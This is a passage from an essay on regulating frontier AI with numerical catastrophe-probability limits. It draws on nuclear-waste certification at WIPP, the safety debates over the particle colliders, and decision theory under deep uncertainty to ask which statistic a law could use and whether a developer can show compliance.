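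Frontier AI is closer to the case of a shared defect, because many deployments are copies of the same model. Thousands of products can run on one set of weights, and if training has left those weights with a dangerous tendency, every copy has it. A prompt that defeats the filters in one product will probably work in others that use the same filters. Chance still plays a part, since a defect may do harm only where a capable attacker finds it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a defect, and the defect would give each deployment a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Each deployment's overall probability of catastrophe is then one in a thousand. The chance of at least one catastrophe among 1,000 deployments is 1 percent, compared with about 63 percent if the deployments' risks were independent.

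In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural safety, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned engineers that ignorance can make events depend on each other, and that an analyst who doesn't represent this ignorance correctly may overlook the dependence.

Using models from several companies reduces the dependence between failures less than one might hope. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which coding agents running 23 different AI models wrote 48 versions that also had substantial common failures. It also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than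 half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Better models won't necessarily help, since a comparison of many pairs of models found that errors became more correlated as capability rose.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this comes from the questions themselves, because when something unlikely happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how alike models seem depends on what one assumes independent models would do. This matters less to a regulator than to a researcher who wants to know why models agree,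 because models that fail together on a hard task do as much damage as models that fail together because of their training data.

### A distribution over an unknown frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave risk analysts a way to separate chance from ignorance. They thought frequentists and Bayesians were both right but were using one word for two ideas. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Someone can answer "Will the next toss be heads?" with a single probability. Answering what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads takes a distribution that shows how strongly the person believes in each possible share.

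For a power station, they imagined running it for millions of years and counting the accidents. Nobody knows what the count would be, so the analyst spreads belief over the possible frequencies. The frequency represents chance, and the spread of belief represents ignorance. The probability of an accident in a single trial is then the average of the possible frequencies, φ, weighted by how much the analyst believes in each:

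P(accident) = Σ φ × P(φ).

Harm varies in size, so Kaplan and Garrick drew a curve showing how often harm would exceed each level. If those frequencies are uncertain, the single curve becomes a family of curves. Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was not enough to communicate risk. To apply their method to an AI deployment, an assessor has to imagine repeating the deployment and decide what may vary between repetitions, which is an old difficulty. Separating chance from ignorance can then show whether a low figure comes from good evidence of safety or from a small probability that the deployment is very dangerous.

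### The same model passes and fails

Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that a model is sound and would cause 10⁻⁸ catastrophes per deployment-year. The remaining 1 percent of belief is on a hidden defect that would raise the rate to 10⁻³. The law sets a limit of 10⁻⁶. The mean of the assessor's distribution is

0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

| Statistic | Rate per deployment-year | Verdict at 10⁻⁶ |
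|---|---|---|
| Median | 10⁻⁸ | pass |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻⁸ | pass |
| Mean | 10⁻⁵ | fail |

Although the assessor has settled the numbers, the developer can't tell whether it has complied until the rule specifies which statistic to use. On Kaplan and Garrick's account, the mean is the probability that a single deployment ends in catastrophe within the year. A Bayesian who took "probability" in a statute literally would therefore use the mean, and the model would exceed the limit by a factor of ten.

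If a rule instead uses the 95th percentile, the assessor must be 95 percent sure that the rate is below the limit. The developer can then ignore any possibility the assessor considers less than 5 percent likely, however terrible. Even if the defect made catastrophe certain, the 95th percentile would still be 10⁻⁸.

The mean isn't always the stricter test. If an assessor assigns a 90 percent probability to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and 10 percent to a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the mean is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which passes, but the 95th percentile is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which fails. The mean is still the better choice for catastrophes, where the worry is usually a small probability of something very bad.

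The mean's weakness is that it can depend almost entirely on the belief that is hardest to defend. If the assessor in the table had put 0.09 percent on the defect instead of 1 percent, the model would have passed. Specifying the mean makes the limit well defined for a given distribution, but assessors with different priors may still disagree.

The mean for one deployment also doesn't determine the risk from many copies. If 1,000 copies run for a year and share the same unknown rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.63 percent. Treating the copies' risks as independent, at 10⁻⁵ each, would give 1 percent.

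### How US law chose a statistic for nuclear waste

The US government faced this choice at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where the Department of Energy buries radioactive waste from nuclear weapons production, including contaminated rags, tools and sludge. The waste lies 2,150 feet underground in a bed of salt that slowly closes around the containers. Before disposal could begin, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to certify that the site would comply with the agency's rules.

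The main rule, 40 CFR 191.13, contains two probability limits. In the wording that CustomsMobile's *Containment requirements* reproduces, there must be a "reasonable expectation" that total releases of radioactive material over 10,000 years will have

- less than 1 chance in 10 of exceeding a set quantity, and
- less than 1 chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that quantity.

The rule did not specify how to treat ignorance about the site. In non-binding guidance, printed in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 191*, EPA assumed that assessors could combine all the uncertainties into a single curve, but cautioned that relying only on numerical predictions might not be appropriate. EPA gave a binding answer in its *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification* (1996), which set compliance criteria for this one repository.

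Section 194.34 of those criteria, which FindLaw's *Results of performance assessments* prints in full, requires a calculation much like Kaplan and Garrick's. The Department must choose a probability distribution for each uncertain property of the site, draw random values from these distributions, and use them to calculate curves. Each curve shows the probability that releases will exceed any given level. A curve's shape reflects chance events, such as people drilling into the waste while looking for oil. The curves differ from one another because of ignorance, for example about how readily the radioactive elements dissolve in brine. The Department must then show with at least 95 percent statistical confidence that the *mean* of the curves meets the limits in 191.13.

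The section also determines how many curves the Department needs. There must be at least a 95 percent chance that the highest curve lies above the 99th percentile of all the curves the method could produce. For n independent draws, this means

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 300 draws. The US Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) describes how the Department drew 300, in three batches of 100, and simulated 10,000 possible futures for each curve. It averaged the curves in each batch and used the differences between the three averages to calculate the confidence limits.

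EPA announced its decision in EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998), which found that the repository would comply. It had first found inconsistencies in some of the Department's inputs and made the Department repeat the calculation. It also attached four conditions, one of which required the most robust of the proposed designs for sealing off the waste panels. Congress had directed EPA to review compliance every five years, and the results at the one-in-a-thousand level were as follows, in multiples of the set quantity:

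| Calculation | Mean | Upper 95 percent confidence limit | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 certification | 0.38 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 2004 review | 0.60 | 0.68 | 10 |
| 2009 review | 1.10 | 1.77 | 10 |
| 2014 application | 0.26 | 0.38 | 10 |

The choice of statistic mattered in 2009. The mean release of 1.10 was higher than the 90th percentile of 1.00 because a few curves with large releases pulled it up. One of the 300 curves also broke the one-in-ten limit. EPA examined that curve and decided that it did not affect compliance, since the rule applies to the mean. If the law had required every curve to comply, the repository would have failed. For radiation doses, the same criteria require the 95 percent confidence to cover both the mean and the median, according to J. J. Keller's copy.

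### What the 95 percent covers

The confidence requirement covers only sampling error. It limits how far the mean of 300 curves is likely to be from the mean of all the curves the same program could produce. If the program is wrong, drawing more curves makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the program's error.

The 2004 application contained mistakes of this kind. The Department of Energy reports that two of the three batches used incorrect input files, so some values repeated when they should have varied, and that the program left out part of one release calculation. Reviewers found these errors by checking the work, and the Department had to run the calculation again. The confidence limits could not have revealed the omission, because it affected every curve.

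The model of *spallings*, solid waste that gas pressure would push up a borehole, had a deeper problem. EPA explains that an expert panel judged it inadequate because it left out some of the ways this could happen. The Department then built a more realistic model and showed that the original always predicted larger releases, so the panel and EPA accepted the original results as conservative. That decision was reasonable, but it was based on physical arguments and experiments, not on the 95 percent figure.

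The criteria also left some kinds of ignorance out of the curves. Commenters objected that future drillers might clear their boreholes with air instead of mud, which could release more waste. EPA replied that the Department did not have to include air drilling because it was not current practice in the region, but EPA modelled it anyway and found releases within the range already calculated. A similar rule for AI might let developers assume that attackers will keep using today's methods. That assumption would be much harder to defend, because drillers are not trying to release the waste, while attackers look for new methods because the old ones have stopped working.

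A second assessor using the same program and input distributions would get nearly the same mean for the repository. Others can therefore check the calculation, but the regulator still had to judge whether the program and the distributions were good enough.

### Can an assessor turn ignorance into chance?

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the analyst's model, because analysts class it as ignorance only if they see a way to reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as chance, though someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better. Similarly, whether a terrorist group will try to misuse a model this year is chance to the developer, but an intelligence officer who has infiltrated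 the group may already know.

Whether uncertainty is counted as chance or ignorance matters for a rule that uses percentiles. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, compares two ways to model a region. One analyst assumes that earthquakes strike at random places, while another assumes that they come from particular faults whose positions nobody knows. Both may get about the same mean hazard, but the second counts much more of the uncertainty as ignorance, so their medians and percentiles can be very different. A decision that uses the median or a percentile therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

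A developer could exploit this. In the earlier example, a model has a 1 percent probability of a hidden defect. If the assessor treats that uncertainty as ignorance about this particular model, the 95th percentile is 10⁻⁸ and the model passes. But the assessor could equally say that one training run in a hundred produces the defect by chance, so models trained this way cause catastrophes at an overall rate of 10⁻⁵. Because this description has only one rate, the median and every other percentile equal 10⁻⁵, and the model fails. The model and everyone's beliefs about it are the same under both descriptions. The mean is also 10⁻⁵ under both, which is a strong reason for a law to use it.

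Engineers still have good reasons to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that chance belongs to the structure and ignorance to the person analysing it, and that blending them can bias an analysis and mislead its readers. In their example, a structure has an average strength of 50 and carries an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If both are normally distributed, the structure has a 0.27 percent probability of failing. That figure assumes that the engineer knows the averages exactly. If the average strength could be anywhere from 45 to 55, the failure probability could be from about 0.06 to 1 percent, and testing more samples would narrow the range.

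The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also find the distinction useful within a given model, because it shows which uncertainties research could reduce. The National Academies point out that a sensible person would offer the same bet on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is chance, as after it has landed unseen, when the uncertainty is ignorance. Once the coin has landed, though, somebody can look at it. *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must decide at once, but not to someone who can wait and learn more. A regulator can often wait, so it could use the mean to decide whether an AI model passes and the spread around the mean to decide which further tests to demand.

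### Falling out of compliance without changing anything

Testing a model can change the developer's legal position without changing the model. Suppose the developer whose mean is 10⁻⁵ pays for a test that reliably detects the defect. The test has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing, which would lower the mean to 10⁻⁸ and let the model pass, and a 1 percent chance of finding the defect, which would raise the mean to 10⁻³.

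Experience in use can have the same effect. If all copies share the same unknown rate and otherwise fail independently, about 2,300 deployment-years without a catastrophe would bring the mean below 10⁻⁶. A classical test would need 3 million, far more, because it does not use the assessor's initial near-certainty that the model was sound. But the chance of a catastrophe during those 2,300 deployment-years is about 0.9 percent, almost all of it from the possibility that the defect is real. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a regulator could set less stringent requirements for some systems early in their working lives, as an open political decision about acceptable risk. Here, that would mean accepting the 0.9 percent chance of a catastrophe.

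Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk always depends on what the observer knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Whether a model meets a limit on the mean likewise depends on what the assessor knows about it, so newly published research may put a company in breach from one day to the next, even if the model has not changed.

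Laws often work this way, though it may seem unfair to the company. An inspector who finds a crack in a bridge closes the bridge, even though it was just as weak the day before. Regulators withdraw medicines when they learn of new side effects. People can't act on facts that nobody knows, so a rule meant to guide decisions has to depend on the available evidence.

Applying the limit to the mean has a real flaw, which is that it can give developers an incentive to avoid finding out more. A developer whose model fails has a reason to investigate, but one whose model passes may not. If the assessor thought there was only a 0.05 percent chance that the model had the defect, the mean would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the model would pass. Testing for the defect would cost money and could only leave the verdict unchanged or turn it into a fail. The National Academies describe a similar imbalance for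 buildings. If the estimated earthquake hazard later rises above a legal limit, the owner faces large costs to strengthen the building, but if the estimate falls, the owner gains little. They advise decision makers to consider how much the mean might change in future.

The law can reduce this problem by making investigation compulsory. At the waste repository, the Department of Energy must report significant changes, EPA can request more information at any time, and reviews take place every five years whether or not the Department wants them. EPA can revoke the certification if it becomes clear that the site can't comply. The estimates changed between reviews, partly because the waste and the design had changed, but even the highest upper confidence limit was less than a fifth of the legal limit.

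A wide margin protects against gradual revisions like these but offers little protection against the discovery of a shared defect. A model with a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is at half the limit, and finding the defect would put every copy at 1,000 times the limit at once. The regulator would then have to withdraw a model that many people depended on. A review every five years would also come too late for models that developers replace within months. A law that limits the mean would therefore have to specify which tests for shared defects developers must run before release, when a bad result can still prevent it.

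## Does deep uncertainty leave a number to comply with?

An assessor can calculate a mean only after assigning a probability to the hidden defect, such as 1 percent or 0.05 percent. Sometimes the evidence doesn't favor either figure over the other, or over many higher, lower and intermediate figures. Under the law, the assessor would still have to determine whether the probability of catastrophe is below one in a million.

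### Knight, Keynes and an urn

Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921 to explain profit. A firm that knows the odds of a fire can insure against it, so the fire becomes an ordinary cost. Profit, he argued, is the reward for facing uncertainty that nobody can measure, which he called "radically distinct from the familiar notion of Risk". John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. He counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain, but not roulette. On uncertain matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Cass Sunstein, a Harvard legal scholar who quotes both men in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, holds that this kind of uncertainty is real and that regulators sometimes face it, possibly with AI.

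Many economists disagree, because they think people's bets reveal their probabilities even for unique events. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked for bets that reveal none. He imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
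|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people he asked preferred I to II, and IV to III. If they were acting on probabilities, the first preference would mean that

P(red) > P(black),

and the second that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first, so no set of probabilities fits both choices. Ellsberg tried such problems on leading decision theorists and let them reconsider. Several kept their choices, including Leonard Savage, even though those choices violated his axioms. Howard Raiffa, another theorist, thought people might just need more practice with the axioms. The experiment can't settle whether he was right, because it concerns what thoughtful people want to do, not what they ought to do.

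Ellsberg's explanation was *ambiguity*. People care about how likely an event seems, but also about how much information they have and whether it is reliable and consistent. He expected ambiguity to be high for the results of research and development and for the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Someone assessing a new AI model that attackers will try to misuse faces both.

### Three different problems

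The term "deep uncertainty" covers several situations that call for different remedies. In the one Sunstein focuses on, people can list the bad outcomes but can't say how probable each is. For example, it is easy to describe thieves stealing a model's weights and using them to attack a power grid, but hard to defend an estimate of how likely this is in the coming year. Better intelligence about the thieves would make the estimate easier to defend.

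Experts may also disagree about the causal model. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their ability to develop viable weapons. That is reassuring if planning is the hard part of such an attack, but much less so if the hard part is laboratory work, which a planning exercise doesn't test. Experts who hold either view could arrive at a precise probability, but they would disagree about how much weight to give each one in an average. An experiment that tests which view is right would help more than repeating the same exercise with more teams.

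Finally, some outcomes may be missing from everyone's list. Sunstein calls this ignorance and distinguishes it from Knightian uncertainty in the narrow sense. When chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, they could check whether the gases were poisonous or flammable. Nobody listed damage to the ozone layer as a hazard until the 1970s, so checking the listed hazards more carefully would not have revealed it.

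### A range and three rules

The statistician Peter Walley based his theory of imprecise probability on two betting prices. For a ticket that pays $1 million if a release causes a catastrophe, a cautious assessor might pay at most a tenth of a cent, refuse to sell for less than $10,000, and neither buy nor sell at prices in between. Dividing these two prices by the payout gives the assessor's *lower probability*, 10⁻⁹, and *upper probability*, 10⁻².

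In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed how someone could act on such a range. Under their rule, a person calculates each option's expected value using the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the option with the highest result. This accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. Someone who follows the rule chooses bet I, where the chance of winning is exactly 1/3, over bet II, where it could be as low as 0. They also choose bet IV, where the chance is exactly 2/3, over bet III, where it could be as low as 1/3.

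Failure-free testing narrows a range from the top. Under a model that Walley proposed for assessors who start with almost no information, n independent clean trials leave the probability that the next one fails somewhere between

0 and s / (n + s),

where s is a measure of caution, usually 1 or 2. If s is 2, a thousand clean trials bring the upper end down to 0.2 percent, and it takes about 2 million to reach 10⁻⁶. The lower end is zero throughout.

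Now suppose that an assessor's range for a release is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² and the limit is 10⁻⁶. The law could use any of three rules:

| Rule | Verdict | Who has the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| The upper end must be below the limit | fail | the developer, who must rule out every probability above the limit |
| The lower end must be below the limit | pass | the regulator, who must rule out every probability below the limit |
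| The whole range must lie on one side | no verdict | whichever side loses by default |

A law that requires the whole range to lie on one side of the limit must also specify what happens when the range straddles it. If a developer needs permission to release a model, the model can't be released, as under the upper-end rule. If a developer may release anything the regulator hasn't prohibited, the release goes ahead, as under the lower-end rule.

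The upper-end rule can sometimes be checked even when the probability isn't well defined. Two assessors with ranges of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ would both fail the model. But they might also fail a harmless model because nobody knows much about it. And once research has brought the upper end near the limit, one assessor may put it at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and another at 5 × 10⁻⁶, since each must judge which pessimistic hypotheses are still credible.

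Averaging over the range doesn't avoid the choice of rule, because the result depends on how the assessor weights the values. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the probability is below the limit, but if every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance is 3 in 7, or 43 percent. An assessor who doesn't know where in the range the probability lies has no reason to prefer either weighting.

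Ellsberg proposed a compromise, which gives some weight to the best estimate and the rest to the worst case. Ellsberg thought that this described many people, who don't expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat likelier than their best estimate implies. Suppose the best estimate is 10⁻⁸ and the worst case 10⁻². With weight w on the worst case, the release passes if

(1 − w) × 10⁻⁸ + w × 10⁻² < 10⁻⁶,

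so w must be below about 1 in 10,000. A regulator would find it very hard to defend a weight of 1 in 100,000 against someone who preferred 1 in 1,000.

Some writers on AI would put the burden on developers. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits *maximin*, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considers the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. He lists four conditions under which it is attractive, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable". To apply that condition, a regulator needs at least a rough probability, which is unavailable under deep uncertainty. The upper-end rule is milder than maximin because it allows a release if even the highest credible probability of catastrophe is tiny, but somebody must still decide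 which probabilities are credible.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A developer might try to escape the range by producing a careful calculation with a single low answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an answer holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The calculation gives P(X | A), but the law asks about P(X), which is

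P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹, the chance of a flaw in the argument is 10⁻³, and the risk if there is a flaw is also 10⁻³. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The calculated risk is a thousandth of the limit, but the total risk slightly exceeds the limit. A more precise calculation would not help, because even if it showed that catastrophe was impossible, the possible flaw alone would contribute a risk of one in a million.

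A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb knew the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and it yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

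Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is already close to zero, correcting a flaw can lower it very little but could raise it a great deal. This is their answer to the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the reported 10⁻⁹ should stand, the overall estimate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported figure.

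The weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. It could be almost anything, because a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. If it is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³, the total falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the release passes easily, but if it is 10⁻¹, the total is 10⁻⁴. An assessor who can't narrow down P(X | not A) at all is left with a total anywhere from about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, which is again an imprecise probability.

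A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is again 10⁻³, the total risk would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Two risk models for the same AI system would rarely be this independent, since both would probably rely on the same capability tests and guesses about attackers.

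### The particle colliders

Physicists had this dispute over a machine that, on some speculative theories, could have destroyed the Earth. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in print that it might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of a new form of matter. The fear was that a stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek thought a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story, and the laboratory's director asked four scientists, including Wilczek, for a report, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

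Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a limit on the risk that did not depend on theories of strangelets. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which sometimes collide in space much as gold nuclei do in the machine. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would have ended up in the gas that forms stars, and would later have destroyed stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers would have noticed if this had raised the supernova rate by half. From this the three physicists calculated that a single collision at RHIC had less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk was below

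10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

They concluded that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years.

Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the bound did not show this. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over 500 million years would be one, giving about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Over the planned ten years the bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸, and multiplying by 6 billion people gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that the bound was not an estimate of the true risk, which might well be zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Also, no one had said how much confidence the assumptions behind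 the bound deserved.

Kent also thought that society and experts with no stake in such an experiment should agree on an acceptable risk before it takes place. British rules for nuclear waste capped the annual risk of an event that might kill about five people at one in a million. Scaling that cap to an event that would kill everyone on Earth suggested to him a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists who had calculated the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply it by the world's population, as Kent reports. Kent found this a poor answer, and it is hard to disagree, because the multiplication is ordinary risk analysis. The Brookhaven panel had a better reply. Its first draft had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but the panel withdrew this after Kent's criticism. In the revised version, *Review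 of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues decline to say what probability would be acceptable and rely instead on theory. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small strangelets would have to last long enough and be negatively charged, and the collisions would have to produce them. The panel considered each of these unlikely. For the worst case, they write that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

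Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already accepted that the possible flaws in the bounds did not affect the theoretical arguments, so the dispute was largely about whether the numbers added anything. The numbers were less solid than they looked. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 percent. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument had ignored a selection effect. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected bound was 10⁻¹² a year, about 2,000 times *lower* than the supernova bound, though it depended on further assumptions.

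When CERN, the European physics laboratory, prepared to start its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the main worry was microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that cosmic rays have already repeated the collider's programme about 10³¹ times across the universe. They also argue that such black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, and neither shows any harm. If the black holes were neutral as well, dangerous ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The review concludes that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat". Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers a possible failure of the one before.

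The detailed study behind those layers gave no probability of disaster, but its co-author Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger that a regulator can learn almost nothing from such a figure. Ord and colleagues make the generous assumption that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw. Even then, keeping the expected deaths below 1,000 would require the risk of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15 percent, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low.

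So regulators would have struggled to enforce a numerical limit even in this case, where assessors could draw on well-tested theories and billions of years of natural collisions. Assessors of frontier AI models have no comparable natural record and no theory that predicts what a trained model will do.

### Catastrophes nobody has listed

A risk model adds up the routes to catastrophe that its authors have thought of. If the routes don't overlap,

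P(catastrophe) = P(listed routes) + P(unlisted routes).

Suppose a developer lists ten routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the limit. The model complies only if the routes the developer missed add less than another 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Carpenter and colleagues regard this as worse than Knightian uncertainty. Probability theory assigns numbers to a defined set of events, and they argue that its basic assumptions fail when nobody can list or describe those events. Drug regulators rarely have this problem, since they already know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often a drug causes it. But medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

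The claim is too strong if taken literally. A law can define catastrophe by its result, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident, and an assessor can then group all the missing routes into a single event called "any other route". This is mathematically valid, but the assessor has no evidence for estimating that event's probability, so the objection still holds in practice.

Their remedy, "dark speculation", is to imagine catastrophes that nobody has imagined yet. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The agency then publishes the results and starts on another story. They take the idea from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which has asked insurers to work out their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. In one of their own stories, a terrorist uses an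 AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars.

The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent because insurers didn't have to estimate the probability that the bomb would go off, which is the kind of estimate a legal limit would need. They had to estimate only their losses if it did, and underwriters can do that from property values and wind patterns. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't eliminate the ambiguity, but they expect it to make estimates more complete and to temper exaggerated fears by making people spell them out.

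As a compliance test, the process would also reward developers for thinking of fewer stories, because each new one can add to the total risk. A developer that stopped after ten stories would report a lower risk than a more thorough rival with the same model. Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the stories to be independent of those who estimate their probabilities. For a legal limit, the writers would also have to be independent of the developer.

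In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Bronwyn Howell starts from the same ignorance but reaches the opposite policy conclusion. She argues that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses. Learning from harm is reasonable when the harm is small enough to recover from, but a poor plan for the events a catastrophe limit is meant to prevent.

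### Does every decision imply odds?

Bayesians can still reply that a regulator reveals odds whenever it allows or blocks a release. Ellsberg accepted this reasoning where people have good information. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had claimed that if cricket captains roll a die to decide who bats first, and Australia does so only on a one, nobody can say which side will bat first. Ellsberg replied that he would gladly bet on England, which would bat first on any of the other five numbers.

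Suppose a release is worth a benefit B and a catastrophe would cost L, both in dollars. A regulator that cares only about expected value allows the release if p × L < B, that is, if

p < B / L.

If releasing a model would bring a benefit of $1 billion and a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion, a regulator that allows the release is acting as if the probability of catastrophe is below one in a thousand, even if it insists that the probability is unknowable.

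But this is much too weak to show that the release meets a limit of 10⁻⁶. Allowing a release worth $1 billion would imply a probability that low only if the regulator valued the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. The implied probability also depends on how the regulator values lives, so the same decision by two regulators can imply very different probabilities. And if regulators choose as most people did in Ellsberg's experiment, no single set of probabilities fits all their decisions.

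The deeper problem is that using implied odds to show compliance is circular. Implied odds describe the person who decides, and the decision adds no information about the model. A developer that releases a model implies that it considers the risk worth taking. If that counted as evidence of compliance, any developer could show compliance just by releasing its model.

Implied odds are more useful for holding the regulator to account. If the regulator allows one model and blocks another that offers the same benefit and could cause the same loss, it has treated the blocked model as more likely to cause a catastrophe. The blocked model's developer can then ask what evidence supports the difference, and the regulator can answer without claiming to know either probability.

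## Can current AI risk models produce a number that an auditor could check?

A regulator that has to explain why it judged one AI system more dangerous than another could cite a *risk model*, a calculation that breaks a possible harm into steps, as in probabilistic risk assessment. An auditor can examine each step, which isn't possible with a bare opinion.

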